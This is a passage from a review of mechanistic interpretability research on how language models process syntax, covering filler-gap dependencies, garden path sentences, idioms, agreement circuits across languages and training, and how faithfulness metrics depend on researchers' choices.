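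In *Causal Drawbridges*, Boguraev and Mahowald (2026) added a control to DAS that the 2025 study lacked. They trained a second direction at each position with the labels flipped and subtracted its score from the first's, which helps separate the model's own mechanism from what DAS can produce by itself.

### A model trained on a child's share of text

The Pythia models read far more text than any child hears. Desai and Nair applied DAS to a model with the architecture of GPT-2 small, trained on about 100 million words. The corpus includes speech to children, television subtitles and simplified Wikipedia articles, and its size approximates what an English-speaking child has heard by the age of 12. They compared direct questions with topicalization, which is almost absent from speech to children. After 100 million tokens of training, the scores were:

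| Direction trained on | Tested on questions | Tested on topicalization |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 10.56 | 6.21 |
| Topicalization | 7.82 | 9.79 |

The directions transfer to other constructions, but they work better on the one they came from. Desai and Nair predicted that questions would be the better source because they are common, but found the opposite. They suggest the model may have developed a more specific representation for questions. The paper is inconsistent about whether the difference persists with further training.

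Scores for questions were around 0.8 after 1 million tokens and 3 after 10 million, and passed 8 only after about 50 million. Children show sensitivity to filler-gap dependencies at about 18 months, and 10 million words is roughly what children have heard between the ages of two and five. Desai and Nair conclude that predicting the next word is not enough to learn these generalisations from human amounts of input, and that people need biases specific to language.

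The evidence supports a narrower claim, that this model needs more words than children do. The model learned only from text, while children also learn from sounds, their surroundings and other people. Also, no DAS score corresponds to what an 18-month-old can do. The threshold of 8 for a strong effect comes from the uncorrected Pythia scores in *CausalGym*, which fell sharply once the researchers corrected for arbitrary words.

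Behavioural tests also suggest that models do not learn some of the finer restrictions from small amounts of text. In *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026), models trained on 10–100 million words did not learn that certain clauses, known as islands, cannot contain the gap for a filler outside them. Children are sensitive to some islands from about age three.

### Do these experiments test a linguistic theory?

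Linguistic theory shaped these experiments before they were run. Little on the surface of "Who did the man like?" and "Actually, the boy the man liked" suggests that they belong together. The researchers took the list of constructions from the literature, decided where each gap is, and lined up the templates position by position. They also had to choose a gapless partner for each sentence. For "It was the boy that the man liked", they chose "It was clear that the man liked the boy", which removes the filler but also changes the meaning of "it" and the role of "that".

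According to *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), researchers who use DAS also treat a good fit as sufficient evidence that the model implements the algorithm they proposed.

Even so, the experiments do test whether models process the members of a group alike, because the important heads could have differed from one filler-gap construction to the next. They did differ for "any", where the patching method was the same and the list also came from linguistics.

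These comparisons are a much weaker test of theories about human grammar. Boguraev and colleagues acknowledge that transfer may be imperfect either because the models have a noisy version of a clean human rule or because the categories are fuzzy in people too. If both explanations are acceptable, few results from a model could count against the theory. The comparisons also cover only the constructions on the list and a few controls, so they would not reveal a grouping linguists had not thought of. Amplifying the three heads had wide effects, which suggests that the model's own grouping may be broader than filler-gap sentences.

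Boguraev and Mahowald went further towards deriving the categories from a model. They studied islands formed by "and". Most people accept "I know what she looked down and saw" but find "I know what she hates art and loves" odd. Across 25 models, the strength of the filler-gap effect correlated with human ratings of such sentences at 0.54–0.80. In three models, directions trained on ordinary embedded questions also worked on sentences with "and", and worked better where the model predicted a gap more strongly. The researchers concluded that the usual filler-gap mechanism handles both kinds of sentence but is partly blocked in the odd ones.

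They then trained new directions to separate acceptable sentences from odd ones. To interpret one direction in GPT-2, at the word "and", they ran 100,000 short passages from books through the model and looked at which ones fell at either end. One end had phrases like "crept up and stolen" and uses of "to" that express a purpose, while the other had "meat and bread", "or" and "nor". They hypothesize that "and" links parts of a single event in the acceptable sentences and works as a plain logical connective in the odd ones, with intermediate cases.

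Nobody had given DAS this distinction, and people had to recognise it in the examples. It resembles earlier proposals in linguistics. The direction may also reflect something simpler, such as whether the first verb takes an object. A small classifier that saw only word vectors for the first verb phrase could tell all 16 training phrases apart. Boguraev and Mahowald propose testing the hypothesis on people, for example by checking whether reading "went out and got" primes the same structures as "riding up to him".

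## What happens when a phrase can be read in two ways?

In the experiments on agreement and gaps, each test sentence had a single structure. Other sentences allow two structures until a later word rules one out. Most people who read "After the politician signed the bill" take "the bill" to be what the politician signed, and expect a comma next. If the next word is "was", they have to revise that reading, because "the bill" must be the subject of a new clause. Linguists call a sentence like this a garden path sentence, and people slow down at the word that rules out their first reading.

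Psycholinguists use ambiguous sentences to study whether people consider one structure at a time or several, and what they do when the first choice fails. In *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, Hanna and Mueller (2024) asked whether language models use syntax or shortcuts to process such sentences, whether they hold one reading or several, and whether they repair a reading that turns out to be wrong.

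### 72 sentences in three structures

Hanna and Mueller adapted 72 existing sentences, 24 for each structure, and used the probability of the next word to measure which reading a model preferred:

| Beginning | Garden path reading | Next | Other reading | Next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the politician signed the bill | "the bill" is the object of "signed" | , | "the bill" starts the main clause | was |
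| The guitarist knew the song | "the song" is the object of "knew" | . | "the song" starts a clause ("knew that the song ...") | was |
| The woman brought the mail | the woman brought it | . | someone brought it to the woman | was |

To check the measure, the researchers wrote versions with only one possible reading, using verbs such as "rejected", which needs an object, and "arrived", which cannot have one. Both models they studied, Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B, adjusted their predictions in the right direction. On the ambiguous versions, both preferred the garden path reading after "signed the bill" but the other reading after "knew the song".

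The third structure did not work in Pythia-70M. When only the second reading was possible, the model gave both the full stop and "was" a low probability. Its most likely next word was "to", which fits either reading, so Hanna and Mueller dropped this structure from the main analysis. The measure is also rough for the other two structures, since "was" is only one of many verbs that could follow, but adding more words to the measure made no difference in early trials.

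### Word detectors and clause detectors

Hanna and Mueller used attribution with integrated gradients to find the sparse autoencoder features that most affected the difference between the two probabilities. In Pythia-70M, they found 65 such features for the "signed" sentences and 155 for the "knew" sentences.

Most of the features respond to a single word, and these are mainly in the lowest layers. One is active only on "the", a word that should have no bearing on which reading is right, but the feature still affected the prediction. Several features in the upper layers respond to syntax. One is active wherever a subordinate clause could end, which is at "bill" in the garden path reading and at "signed" in the other. Others detect objects, or the subjects of clauses like "that the song was too long".

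The model therefore uses both structural analysis and shortcuts. But it is hard to say how much of the processing is a shortcut, because any parser has to recognise words before it can work out their structure. A feature for "signed" could be part of a proper analysis, while one for "the" looks more like a shortcut.

To test the labels, Hanna and Mueller changed the features' activations while the model ran. In the "signed" sentences, they set the subject detectors to 2.0 at "bill" and the object detectors to zero. They also switched the clause-end detectors on at "signed" and off at "bill". This made "was" more likely than the comma. The opposite intervention on the "knew" sentences made the full stop more likely than "was", while changing the same number of random features did nothing. Both results held on about 7,950 sentences per structure, from the benchmark that also contains the original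 72.

This is good evidence that the labels describe something the model uses. However, 2.0 is far above the features' average activations on the unaltered sentences (0.27–0.41), so the test shows what the features can do more clearly than how much they normally contribute. In Gemma, the intervention on the "knew" sentences raised the probability of a full stop from 0.0005% to only 0.4% and reduced that of "was" to almost nothing. More than 99% of the probability went to other words, so the experiment suppressed one reading without clearly producing the other.

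### Who wrote the labels?

Hanna and Mueller labelled all 220 features by hand, using the passages where each was most active. They had also tried automatic labelling, but found that language models labelled syntactic features poorly, tending to describe words or topics and miss the syntactic pattern. The clause-end feature shows why this is difficult. It is active in a passage about watching YouTube videos and in another about the release of a video game, at the same position in the sentence.

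They describe this comparison as initial experiments and give no figures for it, and the models available now are much stronger. Later work such as *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) has improved the format of automatic labels, but this does not show that models have become good at recognising syntax. Someone should repeat the comparison on these 220 features, which already have expert labels.

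Even a correct description of when a feature is active may not explain its role. In *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026) found that only some of the features that mark plural nouns in Pythia-70M affect the verb. The label "plural noun" would fit all of them, including those that play no part in agreement.

### What do faithfulness scores of 0.20 and 3.48 mean?

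The ideal score is 1. The circuit for the "knew" sentences scored 0.20, so on its own it reproduced about a fifth of the model's behaviour. The circuit for the "signed" sentences scored 3.48, so its effect was about three and a half times as large as the whole model's.

A score can exceed 1 when a search misses parts that push the other way, as with the GPT-2 circuits that left out the negative name movers. Suppose that one group of features adds 5 to the gap between the two continuations and another subtracts 4, so the whole model has a gap of 1. A circuit that includes all of the first group but only enough of the second to subtract 1.5 would have a gap of 3.5. Hanna and Mueller think something like this happened, and that they missed many important features on one side.

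The formula may also have contributed. The score averages one ratio per sentence, and each ratio divides by the difference between the whole model and the fully ablated one. If this difference is close to zero for a few sentences, their ratios can be very large and dominate the average.

A score close to 1 required many hundreds of features in Pythia-70M and over a thousand in Gemma, too many to label by hand. The researchers labeled smaller circuits in Gemma, with about 180 features each, but these scored only 0.07 ("knew") and 0.23 ("signed").

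The steering results hold despite these scores because the interventions took place in the whole model and don't depend on the circuit being complete. Claims about what the model does *not* do, and estimates of how much of the processing is syntactic, are much less secure.

### One reading or both?

A model could give "was" some probability without representing the structure it belongs to. Hanna and Mueller therefore checked whether features for both readings were active on the same ambiguous input. On average, more than half of the features for each reading were active. The two averages add up to more than 100%, so at least some sentences must have activated features for both readings.

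They also trained probes to predict whether one word depends on another, and applied them to the verb and the final noun. The probes gave each reading a moderate probability in every layer but the last, where they worked poorly. This evidence is weaker because the probes often gave some probability to the impossible reading in unambiguous sentences too.

The features are better evidence because steering showed that they affect the output. It would help to know how active the subject detectors are after "rejected the bill", where "the bill" can only be an object. If they were just as active there, their activity after "signed the bill" would not show that the model was representing a second reading.

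Language models are less surprised than people by garden path sentences, possibly because they hold several readings at once. *Why are language models less surprised than humans?* (2026) tested this on a model that builds explicit parses, limiting how many it could keep at once. The garden path effects grew but stayed far below the human level, even when the model could keep only one parse and it was the wrong one.

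### Does the model repair a wrong reading?

To answer the third question, Hanna and Mueller gave the models complete garden path sentences and asked questions about them. After "The boy fed the chicken smiled", the right answer to "Did the boy feed the chicken?" is no, because someone fed the chicken to the boy. Pythia-70M scored 50% because its answers hardly depended on the question. Gemma got 83% right for the "knew" structure and 71% for the "signed" structure.

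Hanna and Mueller concluded that Gemma neither repairs its first reading nor builds a new syntactic analysis to answer the question. If it repaired its first reading, the subject and object detectors should influence its answers, but the features that influenced the answers overlapped with the earlier circuits by 0% and 0.2%. Many of these features simply favoured "Yes" and were active on phrases like "Of course". Ablating the ten features that most favoured either reading changed the score for the structure they came from by at most one question in 48.

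This is the least secure of Hanna and Mueller's three answers. The circuits found in Gemma left out most of the mechanism, so the two tasks could share many features that the comparison missed. They also acknowledge that they cannot rule out a circuit for reanalysis.

*Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses* (Ding, 2026) examines how the wrong reading affects later text. In "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", a transformer computes its activity at "the deer" before it reaches "ran", and cannot change it afterward. Later words can draw on this earlier activity or on the activity at "ran into the woods", which can reflect the right structure.

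Ding placed the sentence before a new one, "While the nurse washed the baby", and measured how strongly the model treated "the baby" as an object. To separate the effect of the abandoned reading from the effects of the verb and the missing comma, Ding also used versions with "slept", which cannot take an object:

residue = (hunted, no comma − slept, no comma) − (hunted, comma − slept, comma)

Each term is the log odds of the object reading in the new sentence. In the main experiment, the residue was positive in all 22 models and averaged 0.72, which roughly doubles the odds of the object reading. That is about three quarters as large as the effect of a sentence in which "the deer" really is the object.

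Activation patching traced most of the residue to the activity at "the deer". Replacing that activity with activity from the comma version removed 63% of the residue across nine models, and almost all of it in the two largest, which have 32 and 70 billion parameters. Replacing the activity at "ran into the woods" left the residue intact. So the models keep the wrong reading and continue to use it after the sentence has ruled it out.

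A larger residue was not associated with more wrong answers to questions like "Did the man hunt the deer?" This result comes from much larger models than Hanna and Mueller studied, and it agrees with their finding that models use different features to answer a question than to continue a sentence.

The study also shows that a method designed for people can mislead when applied to language models. Psycholinguists had people complete "While the nurse washed" aloud, and found that they gave the verb an object more often after a garden path sentence than after one with a comma. Most of the Llama and Qwen models showed the opposite pattern. Up to 29% of their completions were new garden path sentences without a comma, which hid the residue. Excluding these completions gave the human result in all 12 models tested.

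### Kicking the bucket

An idiom can have the same grammatical structure in its literal and figurative readings. Gomes (2025), in *Anatomy of an Idiom*, studied how Gemma 2 2B arrives at the figurative meaning of eight English idioms. The next word often doesn't reveal this meaning, so Gomes compared the model's activity at the end of "That was a piece of cake" and "That was easy". By layer 4, their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, was about 0.6. When variants such as "a slice of cake" replaced the idiom, it was below 0.45.

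Gomes then ran ACDC with this measure, patching each connection with activity from the "slice" sentence. Unlike the original program, Gomes's version also keeps connections whose removal raises the similarity to "easy" by more than the threshold. Gomes repeated the search with other substitutes, such as "chunk" and "cupcake", and merged the resulting circuits.

Patching head 2.0 lowered the similarity by 0.09–0.20 for six of the eight idioms, but had no effect above 0.01 for the other two, "a piece of cake" and "rocket science". Gomes calls head 2.0 an "idiom head" and considers heads 1.2, 1.3 and 1.5 strong candidates for the same label.

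Head 2.0 seems to have learned particular pairs of words, and it does not detect idioms in general. Gomes calculated how well its queries match its keys for four idioms. The match was 72 for "bucket" and "kicked" but 14 for "sack" and "kicked". The head also seems to have learned some pairs imprecisely, since substitutes for "bucket" such as "pail" matched "kicked" almost as well, at 66 on average. Testing ordinary pairs, such as "washed" and "dishes", would show whether "idiom head" is too narrow a name.

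The circuit also leaves out the step that produces the figurative meaning. Information moves between the words mainly in layers 0–2, but the figurative meaning appears in layers 3 and 4, where the model processes each position largely by itself. Gomes deliberately excluded that processing. The simplified circuits do not generally reproduce the model's behaviour, and the choice of thresholds depended partly on judgement.

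*Tug-of-war between idioms' figurative and literal interpretations in LLMs* (Oh, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares the two readings directly, using 245 idioms and mainly Llama 3.2 1B. After "He would kick the bucket because he was so", words like "old" indicate the figurative reading and words like "angry" the literal one. Ablating the attention heads of layer 1 at the idiom lowered the total probability of the figurative words by 0.30 and raised that of the literal words by 0.16. The early layers therefore retrieve the figurative meaning and suppress the literal one.

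Both readings still influence the prediction. Using patching, the researchers found that the figurative reading travels mostly through the word "because", while a direct route from the idiom to the last word favours the literal reading. They found the same pattern in the other Llama and Qwen models they tested. The model also keeps an alternative reading available in garden-path sentences, but here the researchers could trace a separate route for each reading.

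Oh and colleagues also automated much of the preparation. People had rated how plausible each idiom's literal meaning was in an earlier study, but a larger Llama model wrote the paraphrases and contexts, and its predictions determined which words counted as figurative or literal. This let them study 245 idioms instead of eight, but if the larger model misinterpreted an idiom, that would also affect the measurement.

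### Can one head settle an ambiguity?

"The carpenter cuts the beam with a" can continue with "saw", the instrument used for cutting, or "notch", an attribute of the beam. Arnold and Gröbner (2025), in *Steering Prepositional Phrases in Language Models*, wrote 100 prompts like this for Gemma 2 2B, each starting with two sentences such as "A carpenter has a saw. A beam has a notch." The model chose the instrument 75% of the time and the attribute 4%. When they multiplied the output of attention head 0.2 by a negative number, the shares changed to 33% and 36%.

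The head clearly affects the choice, but it may not be choosing between two structures. It is in the first layer, where the activity at each position still reflects only the word there, so it cannot use an earlier analysis of the sentence. In the examples Arnold and Gröbner print, the instrument also always comes before the attribute, so a head that favoured the first of the two nouns could produce the same result. Reversing the two opening sentences would test this.

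Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, tested how Pythia models handle ambiguous words, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". In Pythia-14M, one attention head seemed to attend from "lamb" to the word that settled its meaning. But in "friendly sort of lamb", it attended mainly to "of", so it was mostly attending to whichever word came before. Pythia-410M had several heads that still attended to the right word after such changes.

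They then ablated the heads and measured how well the model's representations of a word like "lamb" predicted people's judgements of whether two uses had related meanings. In Pythia-14M, ablating the selected heads lowered the explained variance by about 0.03 more than ablating others in the same layer, a substantial loss from a total of 0.15. In Pythia-410M, the extra loss averaged only about 0.001, and the layer that predicted the judgements best showed none. A model therefore doesn't necessarily depend on the heads whose attention best fits the label "disambiguation", perhaps because other heads in the larger model serve the same function.

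## Does a circuit hold in other languages, models and stages of training?

Pythia-14M and Pythia-410M belong to the same family but handle an ambiguous word like "lamb" differently. Such differences affect how much work circuit analysis takes. Yao and colleagues put a great deal of effort into describing agreement in one model at the end of its training. Researchers can reuse an analysis like this for many models if the same circuit recurs in them, but otherwise they have to start again for each model, and perhaps for each language and stage of training.

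A circuit can recur in a loose or a strict sense. Two models may follow the same algorithm, such as discarding the repeated name and choosing the other one. They may also use the same kind of component for a step, such as a head that copies names. In the strictest sense, the exact same component is used in both cases. This sense only applies within one model, when we compare languages, tasks or stages of training. The heads in a layer have no natural order, because the model adds up their outputs, so head 7 in one model has no special relation to head 7 in a separately trained one.

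### Steering Spanish verbs with an English signal

In *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024) looked for agreement circuits in Gemma 2B, an 18-layer model from Google. They patched English pairs such as "The executive that embarrassed the manager" and "The executives that embarrassed the manager", then did the same in Spanish. In English, head 13.7 had the largest effect at the last word. (The main agreement head in Pythia-1b happens to have the same number.) Head 17.4 also favoured the right verb, and head 17.7 favoured the wrong one. All three had the same effects in Spanish.

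The signal from head 13.7 then reaches neurons in the later MLPs, above all neuron 2069 in layer 13. Neurons in Gemma can have large negative activations as well as positive ones. When this neuron's activation is positive, it raises the scores of "are" and "were", and when it is negative, it raises those of "is" and "has". Pythia-1b instead has separate neurons for singular and plural verbs. In both models, though, a head moves the subject's number to the last word and late neurons turn it into a verb form.

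To test whether the signal is the same in both languages, Ferrando and Costa-jussà took the head's outputs on 50 English sentences and found the direction along which they varied most. It separated singular subjects from plural ones. They then changed the head's output on Spanish sentences:

new output = old output ± α · (English direction)

Here α scales the added vector to the length of the output. Adding the direction made the model prefer plural verbs after singular subjects, and subtracting it did the opposite. The other likely words mostly stayed the same. The researchers used no Spanish to find the direction, so this is good evidence that the same component carries the same signal in both languages.

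It is less clear that the model collects the subject's number in the same way in Spanish as in English. The Spanish pairs change the article and the verb inside the relative clause as well as the noun, as in "El ingeniero que ayudó al cantante" and "Los ingenieros que ayudaron al cantante". The head could therefore pick up the plural from "ayudaron", whereas the English verb "embarrassed" has the same form in the singular and plural. Spanish and English are also fairly similar, and Ferrando and Costa-jussà do not claim that the result extends to more distant languages.

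### Agreement in 57 languages

In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2026) used a coarser method to compare many more languages. They started with the 67 types of English minimal pair in BLiMP and seven models of 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters. For each type, they kept the 1% of units whose activation strength best distinguished grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. These units are coordinates of the residual stream, not MLP neurons.

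When the researchers repeated the selection on two halves of the data, they got mostly the same units (63–95%). Zeroing the units for a phenomenon lowered accuracy by 7.6 points on average, compared with 1.7 for random units. But the average drop was 20.9 points in Gemma 3 4B and only 0.8 in a DeepSeek model, so in some models the units may not matter much.

Kryvosheieva and colleagues found that different kinds of English agreement share units. Subject-verb agreement, agreement between determiner and noun ("these cats") and agreement between a pronoun and its antecedent each shared 15–23% of its units with the other two, but only 6–8% with phenomena unrelated to agreement. In a control, the researchers replaced nouns or verbs while keeping the sentence grammatical. The units that responded to this change overlapped with the agreement units by 13%, so some of the sharing may have little to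 do with grammar.

The comparison with other languages used only Gemma. Russian agreement units overlapped with English ones by 10% on average and Chinese ones by 2.2%, while random sets of this size would overlap by 1%. The Chinese figure depends mostly on classifiers, words that come between a numeral and a noun and have to suit the noun. The units for classifiers overlapped with English agreement units by 4%. For the two kinds of Chinese pronoun agreement, the overlap was about 1%, no higher than with English phenomena unrelated to agreement. This is very weak evidence that English and Chinese share a mechanism for agreement.

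The comparison of 57 languages covered subject-verb agreement in number. Languages with similar syntax tended to share more units, with a rank correlation of 0.46 across 1,586 language pairs. In a set of 90 languages, the overlap ranged from 72% between Serbo-Croatian and Czech to zero between Tamil and Breton. But Serbo-Croatian and Czech also have many similar words, and the correlation doesn't separate shared vocabulary from shared grammar. Kryvosheieva and colleagues describe their analyses as mainly correlational. A direct test would ablate the units found with Czech sentences and check whether the model gets worse at agreement in Serbo-Croatian.

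### Opposites in English, French and Chinese

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku gives the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They built an attribution graph for each prompt and grouped its features by hand into supernodes, sets of features that seem to play the same role. The graphs suggested that the model represents the operation, the word and the language separately. The researchers tested this by replacing one at a time:

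| Part replaced | Replacement | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Operation (opposite) | Synonym | A synonym of "small", in the language of the prompt |
| Word ("small") | "Hot" | The opposite of "hot", in the language of the prompt |
| Language | Another language | The opposite of "small", in the new language |

The synonym and "hot" features came from English prompts but also worked in French and Chinese. As with the Spanish verbs, this is stronger evidence than overlap, because the replacement had to produce a particular answer. But the synonym features needed six times their normal activation, which suggests they are only part of the mechanism.

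The circuits are also more alike in their supernodes than in their individual features. Of the 27 features in the multilingual supernodes, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 were influential enough to appear in all three simplified graphs. The features for "opposite" also seem to lead to "large" partly by changing where attention heads attend. The graphs don't show this step because the method treats attention as fixed.

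English has a special position in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The shared features for "large" often have stronger direct connections to the English word than to its translations. But models can share features across languages without working in English and translating the result. In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025) trained models on different mixtures of languages. Even when the mixture contained no English, the models used very similar features across languages and turned them into words of a particular language in later layers.

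Larger models may also share more features between languages. The Anthropic researchers compared the features active on translations of the same paragraphs and found more overlap in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model. The difference between the models was especially large for English and Chinese. The low overlap between these languages in Gemma 3 4B may therefore be weak evidence about larger models.

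### Do the same heads keep their jobs during training?

*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) followed four tasks through the training of Pythia models: indirect objects, subject-verb agreement, the years of a war and gendered pronouns ("So Paul is such a good cook, isn't"). At each saved stage, the researchers used EAP-IG to find the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance.

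Individual heads changed function during training while performance stayed fairly stable. In Pythia-160m, head 4.6 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped being one at 30 billion. Successor heads raise the score of the next item in a sequence, such as "12" after "11". Head 5.9 was the main successor head, but it lost this function towards the end of training, just as head 11.0 became better at it.

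Tigges and colleagues then tested whether the algorithm had changed too. They identified the indirect-object circuit in the fully trained Pythia-160m and measured how much the model depended on each step at earlier stages of training. For example, they measured the effect of patching the route from the S-inhibition heads to the name movers as a share of the effect of patching the routes from all earlier heads to the name movers. The shares were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the last step, and they did not shift dramatically when individual heads changed function.

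This is evidence that the algorithm is stable, but only for indirect objects. The researchers counted only heads that helped the model choose the right name and passed tests for already known kinds of head. A second mechanism could have appeared and disappeared outside those heads without being detected.

The agreement circuit in Pythia-1b also moved to a different head while its behaviour stayed stable. Neurons may change less than heads during training. In the ten versions of Pythia-410m, the neurons that remained important at every stage after step 8,000 made up a median of 85% of the smallest set that each version needed. By contrast, *Representational drift in a code model* (2026) reports that the neurons responsible for a behaviour keep changing after the behaviour itself has settled.

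*Emergence and Localisation of Semantic Role Circuits in LLMs* (Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas, 2025) studies semantic roles, the parts that phrases play in an event. "The courier delivered the package to the" calls for a goal, such as "office", while "The courier delivered the package with the" calls for an instrument, such as "truck". The prompts in each pair differ in their preposition, so part of each circuit may respond to the word "to" or "with" instead of the role.

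The researchers conclude that the circuits develop gradually and that their structure settles before the model depends on them. Their measurements for Pythia-1b don't support that order well. Ablating the instrument circuit consistently hurt performance from step 32, but its structure settled only at step 128. Ablating the time circuit consistently hurt performance from step 512, and its structure settled at step 5,000. The evidence for gradual change is also indirect. They looked for a turning point in how concentrated each circuit was, but its timing was very uncertain, with a range from step 128 to step 114,000 for the time circuit. They therefore could not locate a sudden change, which is weaker than showing that there wasn't one.

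After further training, then, a researcher can keep the old algorithm as a hypothesis but should search for the heads again.

### Can a circuit for one task do another?

If grammatical tasks shared one circuit, researchers could analyse it once and use the result for all of them. Similarly, some neuroscientists argue that the human brain has a language network distinct from the regions for reasoning. Mahowald and colleagues (2024) drew on this work to distinguish formal competence (getting the form of language right) from functional competence (using language to achieve something in the world).

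Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, compared circuits for ten tasks in five models. The five formal tasks included agreement, negative polarity items and plurals of invented words ("one trult", "two trults"). The five functional tasks included capital cities, years and indirect objects. They classed indirect objects as functional because the model has to keep track of who has what.

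For each task, they used EAP-IG to find a circuit with a faithfulness of at least 0.85, then measured how many edges two circuits had in common:

overlap = edges in both circuits / edges in at least one

The median overlap across all pairs of tasks was 0.11, which is what two circuits of 100 edges would have if they shared 20 (20/180). For two formal tasks it was only slightly higher, at 0.15. These overlaps are low even allowing for noise in the search, because when Makou and colleagues repeated their searches for agreement circuits, the results overlapped far more.

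Much of what the circuits share is not specific to any task. Every circuit included every MLP, and removing the edges common to all circuits cut the circuits to half their size or less. The median overlap between tasks then fell only slightly, to 0.10.

The researchers also ran each circuit on the other tasks. A circuit for one formal task had a median faithfulness of 0.11 on another formal task. Between formal and functional tasks, the median was 0.01 in one direction and 0.05 in the other. When the researchers grouped the tasks by which circuits could perform them, all the formal tasks fell into one group. The grouping was even clearer for circuits made of whole components or single neurons.

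Hanna and colleagues give this second measure considerable weight because it counts important edges more than minor ones. It suggests that grammatical tasks have something in common. But at 0.11, the borrowed circuit reproduces only about a ninth of the behaviour, which is too little to save a researcher much work. Closely related constructions, such as questions and clefts, share much more, and the same few heads matter in all of them.

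Hanna and colleagues also object to finding language units by comparing activations, as Kryvosheieva and colleagues later did. A few units in a model can have activations up to 20 times larger than others in the same layer. The comparison tends to select these units, and zeroing them damages the model whatever their role. Two checks by Kryvosheieva and colleagues partly address this problem. When they assigned the labels "grammatical" and "ungrammatical" at random, the selected units overlapped by only 1%. Mean ablation of the units they had identified also did more harm than removing random units.

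### What carries over to another model?

The evidence that circuits hold across models is strongest for the algorithm and the kinds of component. Tigges and colleagues found the main steps of the indirect-object algorithm in Pythia models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Name movers appeared in all of them at about the same point, after 2–8 billion tokens of training. *The Same but Different*, published in 2025, compared English and Chinese on the same task. A multilingual model used one circuit for both languages, and models trained only on English or only on Chinese developed very similar circuits.

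The forum post *antonym heads predict semantic opposites in language models* examines the weights of models of various sizes and architectures and finds attention heads that turn "hot" into "cold" or "north" into "south". A head like this might perform the step missing from the graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku, but outsiders cannot check because the model's weights are not public.

The same kind of head can have a different effect in another model. Copy suppression heads lower the score of the right name in GPT-2, but they help in Pythia because they lower the repeated name's score more than the right name's. The circuit in Pythia-160m also has no duplicate-token heads, while the circuits in larger Pythia models do. A researcher who knows the GPT-2 circuit therefore has a useful list of heads to look for, but still has to find them and measure what they do.

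Aljaafari and colleagues report an overlap of 24–51% between the components of semantic role circuits in different models, and that the connections differ more. This overlap doesn't necessarily show that exact components recur. Aljaafari and colleagues identify a component by its type, layer and number, but heads with the same number in separately trained models need not correspond. If they matched heads by these labels, much of the overlap may come from MLPs, which Hanna and colleagues found in every circuit anyway.

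*Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) found that ablating neurons for the agent, the one who performs an action, hurt the smaller models but improved the larger ones. Neurons for time were important at all four sizes tested. Even the largest model had only 57 million parameters outside its word vectors, so the result is more a warning that findings may not transfer between sizes than evidence about large models.

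Most of the evidence comes from small models. Hanna and colleagues chose models of 2–8 billion parameters because these were the largest their search could handle in 2025. Ding ran patching experiments on garden path sentences in models of up to 70 billion parameters, but did not identify the heads or neurons involved.

The choice of tasks may also make circuits seem more universal than they are. Tigges and colleagues picked tasks that small models can do, and they expect that harder tasks could have a wider range of solutions. When a small model can't do a task, researchers have to study a larger model to learn how the larger model does it. Pythia-70M, for example, answered questions about garden path sentences no better than chance.

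## How far does the result depend on the researcher's choices?

Choosing tasks that a model can already do is partly unavoidable, because otherwise, as Hanna and colleagues point out, there may be no behaviour to localise. But it selects the evidence before any search begins, and many more choices follow. For subject-verb agreement, they include these:

| Choice | Example |
|---|---|
| Operation | Agreement in number, or the expectation of a verb in general |
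| Templates | Only "The keys to the cabinet", or also "The keys to the cabinet often" |
| Words | Only nouns and verbs that are single tokens |
| Control | "Key" against "keys", or "the keys near the cabinet" against "the cabinet near the keys" |
| Metric | The gap between "are" and "is", or the KL divergence over all words |
| Ablation | Zero, an average, or the activity from the paired sentence |
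| Scope | Attention heads only, or MLP neurons as well |
| Cut-off | The top 100 edges, or enough edges for a faithfulness of 0.85 |

The choice of metric or test words can change which parts end up in the circuit. For example, a component that makes all verbs more likely doesn't affect the gap between "are" and "is", but it does affect the KL divergence. Using only single-token words keeps the positions aligned, but it excludes many rare words, and probably far more in languages with long inflected forms.

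### Which grammar, languages and models get studied?

Researchers have been uneven in their choice of languages, models and phenomena, according to a review by Graichen and colleagues. Of the 337 articles it covers, which go up to July 2025, 69% tested only English and 91% included it. BERT accounts for 30% of the results, and BERT and its variants together account for 58%. Unlike GPT-2 and Pythia, BERT reads the text on both sides of a word. Most of the work is on sentence structure, agreement and parts of speech, which are fairly easy to test with existing tools. Researchers have studied pronoun reference, negation, ellipsis and filler-gap dependencies much less.

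Models also tend to do well on the topics researchers study most. On BLiMP, median accuracy is above 85% for every category of agreement, but below 75% for negative polarity items and for islands. Of the 140 mechanistic articles in the review, 79% report clear evidence of syntactic knowledge. These reports are weak evidence about grammar in general, and most come from studies of English alone. Graichen and colleagues wanted to combine the mechanistic results by method and phenomenon, but the articles use more than 80 methods, so the groups were too small and too varied to combine.

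### The ablation partly defines the task

Wang and colleagues reported a faithfulness of 87% for the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, scored the same circuit in other ways. The original test replaced whole heads with averages and treated each word position separately. Changing one setting at a time had these effects:

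| Change to the test | Score |
|---|---|
| Ablate connections instead of whole heads | Higher, with a median well above 100% |
| Use activity from another sentence instead of an average | Lower |
| Make no distinction between word positions | Lower |
| Average over more sentences | Higher |
| Compute a percentage for each sentence, then average the percentages | Higher |

None of these settings is obviously wrong. Miller and colleagues also compared seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same combination. They consider the first result the most worrying because Wang and colleagues described their circuit in terms of connections, so ablating connections tests their claim most directly.

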